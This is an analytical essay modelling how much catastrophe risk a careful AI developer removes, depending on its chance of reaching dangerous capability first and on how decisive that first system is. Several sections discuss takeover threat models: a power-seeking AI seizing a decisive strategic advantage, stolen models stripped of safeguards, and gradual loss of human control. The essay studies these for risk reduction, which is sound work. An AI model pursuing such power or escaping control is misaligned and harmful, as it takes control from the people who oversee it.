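# Does a careful AI developer's safety advantage matter only if it builds the decisive system?

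## What is the argument about being the safer lab in the race?

A frontier AI developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, known in the industry as models. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training a new one takes so much money, computing power and expertise that few organisations try. Some of the people who run or work for these companies build the technology even though they think it could cause human extinction. A common defence of that choice is that other companies will build it anyway and the danger depends on how the developer goes about it, so the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead.

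Three American companies lead AI development by similar margins in December 2026: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT, and Google with Gemini. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the independent research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests of AI ability into one scale with arbitrary units, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. In late October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 and Google's best scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Using a separate test from the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases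 on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and judged Google's Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated. Chinese developers are some way behind. The best open-weight model in October (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was about six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Epoch AI cautions that developers can tune their models to the tests and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively, so the true gap may be larger.

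Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Such a system might pursue dangerous goals strategically, or it might make more innocent mistakes where the stakes are very high. Anthropic compared supervising these systems to judging chess moves. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's, and people who build a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position. Competition adds to the danger because a race could lead companies or nations to deploy systems that nobody has good reason to trust.

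Some of Anthropic's own staff think the risk is high. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk with a background in philosophy, left the foundation Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species, and added that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. In this debate, "catastrophe" means an outcome on that scale, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The term excludes fraud, job losses and accidents from which the world recovers, though these are real harms.

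### Why build it at all

Anthropic defends its decision to build powerful AI in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model should think and behave. The company calls its position peculiar because it is developing a technology that it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It describes the decision as a "calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

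Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justification appeals to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He warns that this reasoning also has bad versions, such as pointing to other builders when one simply wants to take part. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not currently allow any company, including Anthropic, to attempt superintelligence. The argument is therefore for second-best conditions. It has no force if governments have stopped everyone, and little if a careful lab could stop the others by staying out.

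Anthropic also had a reason for working at the frontier that does not depend on winning the race. In a 2023 statement, it argued that safety research needs the largest models. Many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method behaves as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. The company acknowledged that research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

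### Karnofsky's playbook

The idea of a careful lab as one tool among several owes much to Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, and who took leave from the foundation in March 2023 to work on AI risk. Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) offers a set of plays in place of a single plan. Karnofsky thought the world had some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it achieved little more, and he looked for measures that would help a little if they went fairly well and a lot if they went very well, even if others neglected the rest. He named four:

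- alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend;
- standards and monitoring, under which developers test for dangerous abilities and hold back systems that they cannot show to be safe;
- a "successful, careful AI lab";
- information security, chiefly protection against the theft of powerful models.

He didn't claim that any of this was original, and he credited conversations with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman in particular. He noted that the third item was highly controversial and that many of his readers assumed it did more harm than good.

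For Karnofsky, a small success would be a lab that is at least moderately competitive and substantially more concerned about alignment than its peers. It could earn a lot of money and spend it on alignment research and other protective work. It could work out good governance and security practices, which other companies would find far easier to copy than to invent. People worried about alignment could gain experience and credibility there and take both to other companies or government. Karnofsky also thought the lab need not speed up AI development much, so long as it released nothing more advanced than what its competitors had already released. Anthropic had reported some restraint of this kind. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. Karnofsky's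 condition on releases is harder to meet for a lab at the very top of the rankings, where Anthropic now stands.

A large success would be a lead of several months over everyone else. The lab could spend those months running enormous numbers of its first roughly human-level systems on alignment research. It could also use them for threat assessment, which might produce very strong demonstrations of the danger if alignment research could not be automated. Karnofsky expanded on this in a podcast interview that July, which Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. With really powerful systems, he said, "it actually does matter a lot who has them first", and it matters what the owner does with them. One company might immediately use them to make future systems safe, another to build bigger systems as fast as possible, and a third to run a profitable product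 that does nothing about the danger.

Karnofsky had a personal stake in the question. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and at the time she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He discloses this at the start of the playbook's passage on careful labs and warns that it may affect his views. In a footnote, he adds that they would still be married if he disagreed sharply with Anthropic's strategy, and that he rarely comments publicly on particular labs. The disclosure gives readers some reason to discount his favourable judgement, but it does not affect whether his reasoning is sound, and a good part of that reasoning counts against the labs.

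Karnofsky's main reservation was that an AI lab can do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders cannot reliably tell whether its leaders will. Until systems become dangerous enough to threaten everyone's survival, he wrote, a leader, sincere or not, can nearly always argue for moving fast and raising money now in order to stay relevant and do good later. Anyone who helps a lab stay in the race therefore needs to have judged its leaders well, and Karnofsky saw no failsafe way to do that. He called such help the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention on my list", though quite plausibly a good one in many cases. In the interview he added that a profit-driven lab may take the place of people who would have used the same money and skill better, and that it leaves everyone less time to understand what is happening. His host, Robert Wiblin, pointed out that DeepMind (Google's AI lab), OpenAI and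 Anthropic each had supporters who wanted it in the lead. Since they could not all lead at once, the combined effort might only make everything go faster.

Later defenders have kept Karnofsky's reply to the general charge that joining a lab means becoming part of the problem. He granted that a world in which many people push AI forward seems worse than one in which few do. But he argued that most of the people pushing do not believe in the danger or do not care about it, so they will not stop because worried people hold back. He therefore considered the thought "I can't slow down AI that much by staying out of this" plausible enough to weigh on its merits. It is an empirical claim about how much one lab adds to the pace, and it was easier to make for a small lab that was behind than it is for a company that shares the lead.

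### The lab that comes second

Only one of Karnofsky's two kinds of success requires a lab to be in front. A lab in third place can still fund research, set an example and train people, but it has no lead over its competitors to use.

Much of what makes a lab careful applies only to its own systems. It tests its models for dangerous behaviour, guards them against theft, and delays releases when the tests go badly. If a rival reaches the dangerous level first and its system takes control out of human hands, none of those precautions will have applied to that system. If the rival's system turns out to be safe and its owner uses it to keep later systems in check, the world avoids disaster for reasons that have little to do with the careful lab. In both cases, a safer lab that came second may have changed little, and it may have sped up its rivals by competing with them.

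*Dangerous capability* is the level of AI ability at which a badly built or badly guarded system could cause a catastrophe. A lab's *chance of being first*, or p, is the probability that it reaches dangerous capability before any other lab. This is a forecast about a moment that may be years away, so the lab with the best score on this month's tests does not necessarily have the highest p.

The *decisive system* is the AI system whose safety determines whether the catastrophe happens. The first dangerously capable system could be decisive by causing the catastrophe itself, or by giving its owners the means to prevent any later catastrophe. But there may be no decisive system. In Karnofsky's account, developers first have to build powerful AI that is safe, and then somebody has to reduce the risk that anyone else in the world deploys a dangerous system. He thought this could go well without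 any single act settling the outcome, through a growing majority of safe actors who slow or stop the unsafe ones.

The *safety margin*, m, is the chance of catastrophe if a rival's system decides the outcome, minus the chance if the careful lab's system does. It can be small even when the careful lab's practices are excellent. Anthropic distinguished three kinds of world. In an optimistic one, existing techniques already come close to making AI safe, and the company accepted that the stakes of its work are then much lower. In a pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so a careful lab fails just as a careless one does. The margin is large mainly in intermediate worlds, where catastrophe is a real possibility and hard work on safety can avert it.

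The last term is the *counterfactual winner*, the developer that would have been first if the careful lab had not existed or had not competed. If that developer is nearly as careful, the careful lab's victory changes less than it would if that developer were reckless. Identifying the counterfactual winner takes more than checking who is in second place. Carlsmith reports that he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does net good. He adds in a footnote that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's present staff would be doing instead. Some might be working for its competitors, and could make them more careful, faster, or both.

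The rest of the argument uses an example with invented numbers. A careful lab, A, has a 25% chance of being first. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if A's system decides the outcome and 30% if a rival's does, so A's safety margin is 15 percentage points. Real rivals are not equally risky, but the example treats them as if they were, so it does not matter which of them would win if A did not. A is only comparatively safe, since a 15% chance of catastrophe is still a double-digit risk, the size of risk that led Carlsmith to say that a prudent civilisation would not let any company proceed.

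## How much risk does a safer lab remove if one system decides everything?

If a single system decides everything, Lab A's presence lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3.75 percentage points. A's safety margin is 15 points, but A wins only a quarter of the time, and its precautions have no effect when a rival wins.

The calculation needs two numbers for each lab: its chance of being first (p) and the chance of catastrophe if it is (r). Multiplying the two for each lab and adding up the results gives the total:

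total risk = (p₁ × r₁) + (p₂ × r₂) + … + (pₙ × rₙ)

Statisticians call this the law of total probability. It works here because exactly one lab can be first, so the cases do not overlap and the chances add up to 100%. If all the rivals are equally risky, the sum becomes simpler:

total risk = (rivals' risk) − p × m

where p is now the careful lab's chance of being first and m is its safety margin. Without the careful lab, some rival would certainly win and the total would equal the rivals' risk. The careful lab therefore removes p × m.

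In the example, A contributes 25% × 15%, or 3.75 points, and its rivals contribute 75% × 30%, or 22.5 points. The total is 26.25%, against 30% without A. (The risk from A's own system and the risk that A removes are both 3.75 points only because A happens to be exactly half as risky as its rivals.)

Suppose the race is run 400 times. A wins 100 races, and 15 of those end in catastrophe. Rivals win the other 300, and 90 of those end in catastrophe, for a total of 105. Without A, rivals win all 400 races, and 120 end in catastrophe. A's presence therefore prevents 15 catastrophes, all of them in the 100 races it wins.

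That saving is a net figure. In the 100 races that A wins, a rival would have caused 30 catastrophes and A causes 15, but A's 15 need not occur in the same races as the rival's 30. If A fails only where the rival would have failed too, it prevents 15 catastrophes and adds none. If the two labs' failures are unrelated, A prevents about 25 and causes about 10 that the rival would have avoided. The difference between these cases matters to anyone who thinks causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, but not to someone who cares only about the total.

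Under the formula, A's chance of winning also limits how much risk good practice can remove. Even if A's system carried no risk, A would remove only 7.5 points and leave 22.5, because rivals would still win three races in four. If A were certain to win with its present practices, it would remove the full 15 points and leave 15.

### Where the 15% and the 30% come from

The two risk figures come from an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many regulars worry about AI. In a 2025 post (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*), Mikhail Samin told Anthropic's staff that they should not keep releasing state-of-the-art systems while colleagues, including the chief executive, thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction. One commenter asked what would follow if someone at Anthropic put the chance of "doom" at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company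 does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The commenter doubted that most Anthropic employees reason this way but believed that some of the most influential ones do.

The commenter did not claim that the gap between the two numbers settled the question. Such a person would first look to governments for a pause, or for rules that made everyone's development safer. But those might be hard to get, and might be easier with Anthropic at the frontier, where it could lobby, do research and set an example. The person might also think these benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up the race.

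Another reader replied that the numbers were incomplete without the probability that Anthropic builds AGI first and the probability that other companies don't build it afterward. The reader said that other companies would build it by default. The first commenter agreed that "the net impact is definitely not the difference between these numbers".

The commenter also corrected the wording to the risk if Anthropic builds AGI *first*. The calculation depends on that word because it weights two conditions by chances that must add up to 100%, and only one company can be first. Under the original wording, both conditions could be true, since Anthropic and another company can both build AGI. The commenter did not expect the first company to keep a monopoly forever, but explained that some people think it may have a large influence on what the technology is first used for and on the expectations and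 regulations that develop around it. That is a weaker advantage than having the one system that decides whether a catastrophe happens.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter described a situation that fits the formula almost exactly. Three hitmen are trying to kill you. I can't call them off, but I can send a fourth who has very bad aim. Whoever reaches you first will start shooting, and the noise will scare the others away, so I hope mine arrives first. Samin called it a great analogy, except that a lab whose hitman shoots and kills nobody gets "infinite gold". Another reader imagined that the bad shot kills half the time and the others nearly always. If all four are equally likely to arrive first, sending him cuts your chance of dying from about 100% to 87.5%, because he is 50 percentage points less likely to kill you but has only a one-in-four chance of arriving first. This benefit depends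 heavily on the other three running away when he shoots.

The participants disagreed about whether calculations like this were worth doing. One demanded that Samin produce a numerical model in which supporting Anthropic is a bad bet. Another asked whether anyone had a good model in which it is a good bet, and thought Anthropic had the greater duty to supply one because it had far more resources and its work was more dangerous. A third thought some of the ethical considerations could not easily be quantified. Multiplying two guesses will not settle that dispute, but it does show which guesses people need to argue about.

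A lab's chance of being first affects how much risk its safety advantage removes, but it is easy to leave out because it doesn't affect whether the benefit is positive. A commenter discussing *When AI builds itself*, a publication of the Anthropic Institute, argued that a lab's decision-makers can justify racing just by supposing that they care more about alignment than their competitors and have better alignment techniques, unless doom is either almost certain or out of the question. That is correct under the assumptions so far, since any lab with a positive safety margin and some chance of winning lowers the total risk. But A would remove only 0.3 points of risk with a 2% chance of winning, compared with 13.5 points with a 90% chance. If racing also does harm, a benefit of 0.3 points may not outweigh it, so a lab's belief that it is safer than its competitors is no longer enough to justify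 racing.

### What one point is worth

Having A in the race at all is worth 3.75 points. A founder, or a government deciding whether to license the company, might need that number. Most people who work at a lab face a smaller decision and need a different number.

Suppose a safety researcher improves A's practices and its risk falls from 15% to 14%. The total risk falls by a quarter of a percentage point, from 26.25% to 26%, because A's practices matter only in the quarter of races that A wins.

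Suppose an engineer makes A more competitive and raises its chance of being first from 25% to 26%, at the rivals' expense. The total risk falls by 0.15 points, to 26.1%, because a 15% risk replaces a 30% risk in one race out of a hundred. Few individuals could move the odds by a whole point. An engineer who added a tenth of a point would lower the risk by 0.015 points, or about one catastrophe in 6,700 races.

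These values shouldn't be added together, because they describe two ways of reaching the same 3.75 points. If A started out as careless as its rivals, it would contribute nothing, and improving its safety by 15 points, at 0.25 each, would raise its contribution to 3.75. If A started with its present practices but no chance of winning, raising that chance by 25 points, at 0.15 each, would also raise its contribution to 3.75.

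Confusing the three leads people to claim too much for their own work. Samin wrote that dozens of people do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world to have Anthropic at the frontier, though they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their position is consistent with the formula, because moving a point of winning chance to a lab with a margin of 15 points reduces risk, while moving it to a lab with no margin does not. But each of them can claim credit only for a share of the winning chance, at 0.15 points of risk removed for every point, and not for everything that Anthropic's existence achieves. Samin, who thinks Anthropic's participation makes catastrophe both sooner and more likely, urged them to stop, but had no strong objection to alignment research there, which in the example is the work that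 lowers A's own risk.

Labs often have to trade speed for safety. Suppose A could lower its risk by one point, to 14%, by delaying its system for more testing. Its margin would grow to 16 points, and it could lose up to about 1.6 points of winning chance before the delay did more harm than good. With a 60% chance of being first, A could give up 3.75 points for the same improvement, compared with only about 0.3 points if its chance were 5%.

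This calculation therefore gives a careful lab that is behind a reason to speed up. Its better practices have little effect on the world if it will probably lose, so its leaders can tell themselves that they should catch up first and be cautious later. The calculation is the same whether or not a leader is sincere, which was Karnofsky's worry about such arguments.

### Who would have won instead

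So far every rival has carried the same 30% risk. Once the rivals differ, the margin has to be measured against the labs that would have received A's 25% chance of being first if A had never competed:

risk removed = p × (average risk of the labs that would have won instead − A's risk)

The average gives each rival a weight equal to the share of A's chance that it would have taken.

Suppose A has two rivals. B is fairly careful, with a 25% chance of being first and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is. C has a 50% chance of being first and a 35% risk. The average risk when a rival wins is still 30%, and the total risk with A in the race is still 26.25%. How much A reduces the risk now depends on how its chance of being first would have been divided between B and C if it hadn't raced.

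| Who would have taken A's chance | B's chance without A | C's chance without A | Total risk without A | Risk that A removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, in proportion to their own chances | 33.3% | 66.7% | 30% | 3.75 points |
| B alone | 50% | 50% | 27.5% | 1.25 points |
| C alone | 25% | 75% | 31.25% | 5 points |

A is equally careful in every row and the race is the same, yet the risk it removes varies by a factor of four. If A takes its chances of winning only from B, its effective margin is 5 points, and C's recklessness doesn't matter. If A displaced only a lab with a 10% risk, it would raise the total risk by 1.25 points despite being careful, however dangerous the other labs were.

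Careful labs may mainly displace each other, because they draw on the same people. Samin observed that OpenAI once hired a lot of talent because of its nonprofit structure, and that Anthropic now attracts safety-minded people with its public statements. If those people would otherwise have gone to the next most careful lab, A's chances come largely from B. But Samin also mentioned researchers who would refuse to work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which suggests the opposite. Without Anthropic, those researchers would not have strengthened any competitor, and the remaining labs would have divided Anthropic's chance according to their own strengths.

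One of Anthropic's defenders in the thread argued that investors would keep paying for AI research, and researchers would keep doing it, if Anthropic vanished or had never existed, because Anthropic "was just the middleman". The defender expected OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and others to take over its role and lobby against regulation far more aggressively. If funding flows to whoever remains, the first row of the table is the natural guess, but investors might have preferred the lab most like Anthropic, or the one that promised the fastest returns.

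The defender treated "vanished" and "never existed" as one case, but a different lab might win in each. Someone judging whether founding Anthropic was a mistake has to consider what would have happened without it, and its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they used to work. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its engineers and customers would scatter across an existing industry, and that is the relevant case for deciding whether it should stop now. Another participant asked how it would help if the lab most open to criticism dropped out and left the race to the more stubborn ones. Others answered that a company giving up billions because its product might kill everyone would send an unprecedented warning.

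Without A, its chance of building the decisive system might also have gone to no one. When someone in the thread said AGI was coming "whether you like it or not", Samin answered "Nope" and argued that the companies could not carry on if the public understood what forum regulars understand. If half of A's chance would have gone to rivals with a 30% risk, and the other half to a world in which no lab ever reached dangerous capability, the average risk without A would be 15%, the same as A's own. A would then remove no risk. This requires that no one ever builds the system, even later. One commenter guessed that progress would slow by five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped, but someone might still build it eventually. If only one lab withdrew, its chance would more likely go to a rival.

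### What the formula assumes

The figure of 3.75 points holds only under these assumptions:

- One system decides the outcome, and it belongs to whichever lab is first. Nothing that a later lab builds can cause the catastrophe or prevent it. (See "What if later systems can also cause the catastrophe?")
- A's chance of being first really is 25%. The benefit is proportional to this number, so an estimate twice too high doubles the apparent benefit. (See "How can a lab's chance of being first be estimated?")
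- The margin is fixed. A is just as careful in the races it wins as in those it loses, even if it had to hurry to win. (See "Does the safety advantage survive in the cases where the lab wins?")
- A has no effect on how safe its rivals' systems are, whether through its research, its example or its lobbying. (See "What can a safer lab change without being first?")
- A has no effect on the speed of the race. The answer given in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* is that it does so a little, partly because competition makes other companies readier to cut corners. (See "When is the benefit larger than the cost of a faster race?")

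## What if later systems can also cause the catastrophe?

Even if the first dangerously capable system is safe, another lab may soon build an equally capable one that isn't. The figure of 3.75 points for A leaves out this possibility.

*Decisiveness*, or k, is the probability that a safe first system prevents later systems from causing a catastrophe. The calculation so far has assumed that k is 1. In the story about the hitmen, k is the chance that the others run away if the first one to arrive shoots and misses.

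### How a first system could settle the matter

The best-known argument for a high k comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 guide to the chapter on this question, summarised such an advantage as a lead "sufficient for complete world domination". A project that used it to take charge would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. That would include keeping everyone from building dangerous AI, so k would be close to 1 if the singleton wanted to prevent it.

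Whether a project can get so far ahead depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it is about as capable as people. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If the leader is six months ahead and needs one month to go from human level to superintelligence, it finishes before its closest rival starts. If it needs ten years, it still has nine and a half to go when the rival starts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds a fast transition plausible. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

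The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could gain this kind of advantage even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. At 100 times the speed, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of industrial-era progress. But this holds only if the rival is still three months behind after everything has sped up, and a rival with nearly the same technology speeds up too. A few months later, Kokotajlo decided that a key part of his argument was "importantly flawed". He offered an improved version and revised his overall view in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

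A lead might also grow through ordinary economics. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies thousands of times under different assumptions. In the model, better AI is used more widely, which brings experience and profit, and the profit pays for more hardware. In some simulations, imitation and slow investment eroded the leader's advantage. In others, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The model leaves out misaligned AI, misuse and loss of control, so we can learn little about k from it. A rival could fall further behind every year and still build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, because the danger depends on what that system can do, not on how it compares with the leader's.

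Even an enormous lead makes k high only if somebody uses it to stop later systems or to protect the world from them. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. One commenter on Grace's post thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

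Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. A power-seeking AI has a motive to block competitors, and according to the paper *The polarity problem*, it would probably succeed if it gained power quickly compared with the delay before the next such system. But if a power-seeking AI has taken control of the world, the catastrophe has already happened. The question here is whether a safe system would be decisive, and a safe system stops other labs only if the people in charge of it want that and have the means. Power-seeking therefore explains why an unsafe first system might be the last, but it gives much less reason to think that a safe one would be.

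A safe system could also help without dominating anyone, if its owners used it to repair vulnerable software, make other labs' systems safer, or find evidence that persuades governments to stop dangerous projects. This is close to Karnofsky's picture of a growing majority of safe actors. Developers that are behind may also choose to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing over risky technologies, finds that a state that is behind leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. If AI developers behaved like this, some of the danger from later systems would disappear without enforcement.

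### Why a safe first system might not be enough

Grace's post includes a dissent by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology will still progress more slowly than the rest of the world combined unless its advantage makes up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase, so his argument weakens as the labs grow.

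One reader objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if the jump took most of the world by surprise. The two disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump is.

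The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in ability would be enough. People who want their country to win the race, they suggest, imagine some level of AI that dominates everything below it, including the level just before. It may instead take a level-30 system against a level-15 one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list several ways in which a rival could keep the gap from growing that large:

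- It could train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation.
- It could steal the leader's model outright. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three.
- It could sabotage the leader's data centres, or bomb them.

Theft is a particular problem for a careful lab. A thief can retrain the stolen model and remove its safeguards, so the later system that causes the catastrophe could be an altered copy of A's model.

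Experts on war disagree about how much an AI advantage would help. Some fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, making the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that other analysts think spying would make any advantage short-lived. Most of this literature is about states, and a company is in a weaker position. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize the world's. If a government took over A's system, k would depend on that government's choices, and A's good intentions would matter less.

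Winning a race does less to prevent misuse, because anyone with a sufficiently capable model can attempt it. No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in 2026 that releasing one with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months (see "How can a lab's chance of being first be estimated?"), and AISI regards that gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders against cyberattacks could use the leading system to find and fix weaknesses before a similar system becomes freely available. Biological weapons may be harder to defend against, and Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI will favour the attacker there.

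The careful lab will also build later systems itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the risks from AI are "not one-shot", because the first AGI might be safe but a more powerful successor might not be. They also describe how people could gradually lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI under competitive pressure, even if each system does what its users want. A safe first system would not stop this unless it removed the pressure.

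None of these arguments is enough to calculate k. A value near 1 requires either a very fast takeoff and a winner willing to use its lead, or defences good enough to contain every later system. I wouldn't expect either by default when several labs are months apart. A value near 0 also seems unlikely, since a safe and very capable system should help with defence at least a little. The rest of the calculation therefore has to work for values in between.

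### What happens to the 3.75 points

Suppose A has only one rival, B, which has the usual 30% risk. Write rA and rB for the chance that each lab's system causes a catastrophe if nothing prevents it. If A is first:

risk = rA + (1 − rA) × (1 − k) × rB

The first term is the chance that A's system causes the catastrophe. The second is the chance that A's system is safe but fails to prevent B's from causing it. If B is first, rA and rB swap.

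When k is 0.8, the risk of catastrophe is 20.1% if A is first (15% + 85% × 20% × 30%) and 32.1% if B is first (30% + 70% × 20% × 15%). A is first a quarter of the time, so the total risk is 29.1%. It would be 34.2% if A were as careless as B, so A's better practices lower the risk by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 3.75 when k is 1.

| Decisiveness (k) | Risk if A is first | Risk if B is first | Total risk | Removed by A's better practices | Effect of A's presence if only B would build otherwise |
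|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 26.25% | 3.75 points | 3.75 points lower |
| 0.8 | 20.1% | 32.1% | 29.1% | 5.1 points | 0.9 points lower |
| 0.5 | 27.75% | 35.25% | 33.4% | 7.1 points | 3.4 points higher |
| 0 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 10.5 points | 10.5 points higher |

The fifth column follows a simple rule:

risk removed by A's better practices = m × [k × p + (1 − k) × (1 − rB)]

The k × p part covers the races that the first system settles, as before. In the others, both systems could cause the catastrophe, and A's margin matters only if B's system doesn't cause it, which has a probability of 70%. At k = 1 the second part is zero and the benefit is p × m, so the claim that a careful lab's practices count in proportion to its chance of being first is a special case. The share of the benefit that doesn't depend on winning is about two-fifths at k = 0.8 and 100% at k = 0.

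Winning also becomes less valuable as k falls. Moving one point of winning chance from B to A lowers the total risk by k × m, which is 0.15 points at k = 1, 0.12 at k = 0.8 and zero at k = 0, so A should be willing to give up more speed for safety. For a one-point cut in its own risk, A could give up 1.6 points of winning chance at k = 1, about 2.7 at k = 0.8 and any amount at k = 0. Catching up first and being careful later therefore makes sense only if k is high and the safety margin is large.

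Careful practices reduce risk even when a lab is unlikely to win, but the last column shows that the lab's presence can still increase the total risk. At k = 0, A's better practices lower the risk by 10.5 points compared with a careless A, but the risk would be another 10.5 points lower if A did not exist and only B built the system, because A adds a second chance for things to go wrong. (The two figures match only because A's 15% risk happens to equal its 15-point margin.) In this example, A's presence lowers the total risk only if k is above about 0.74.

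The last column assumes that nobody would have taken A's place. If another lab as careless as B would have, the right comparison is with two careless labs, and A's presence lowers the risk by the amount in the fifth column. At k = 0, the risk with A and B is therefore 10.5 points lower than with two careless labs, but 10.5 points higher than with B alone. If one system decides everything, a defender of A has to show that A would displace a more dangerous winner, whereas if later systems matter too, the defender has to show that A doesn't add to the number of builders.

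The model also gives both labs the same k, which may overstate A's advantage. A careful company might be less willing than a ruthless one to shut down other people's projects, or less able to get away with it. Suppose B would certainly stop all later systems but A would have only a 40% chance of doing so. The risk would then be 30.3% if A were first and 30% if B were, so A's victory would make catastrophe very slightly more likely. B's power over everyone else would also be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the use of obedient AI to achieve world domination among the catastrophic risks.

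### When only the most careless lab counts

The two-lab model treats the labs' failures as independent, but they might overlap. Suppose that A's system fails only in circumstances where B's would fail too. If k is 0, the risk is then 30% however careful A is, and even if A does not exist, so A's safety margin does not reduce the risk and its presence does not increase it.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In a common illustration, each resident of a low island builds part of the dyke around the coast. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so nobody gains if a neighbour builds higher than that. In the usual theory of public goods, a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied exceptions like this one, where the community gets only the smallest contribution.

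Independent failures lead to nearly the same result when there are many careless labs. If A has four rivals instead of one, each with a 30% risk, and k is 0, the chance that at least one of the five systems causes a catastrophe is about 80%. That is only 3.6 percentage points lower than it would be without A's better practices, because one of the other systems will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Gan's 2026 model of the AI race also lets any lab cause the catastrophe (see "When is the benefit larger than the cost of a faster race?").

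Hirshleifer contrasted the weakest link with a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. This rule tends to apply when a community needs one overwhelmingly important prize that any member might secure. In AI, the prize might be a system that could protect everyone from unsafe ones. If it worked whenever it arrived, only the most careful lab's safety would matter, and A's margin would count for the full 15 points even if A came second. That assumption is very optimistic, because a reckless lab's system may cause the catastrophe before the protection exists. A race with k at 1 follows neither rule, since the first lab's safety counts whether that lab is the most or the least careful.

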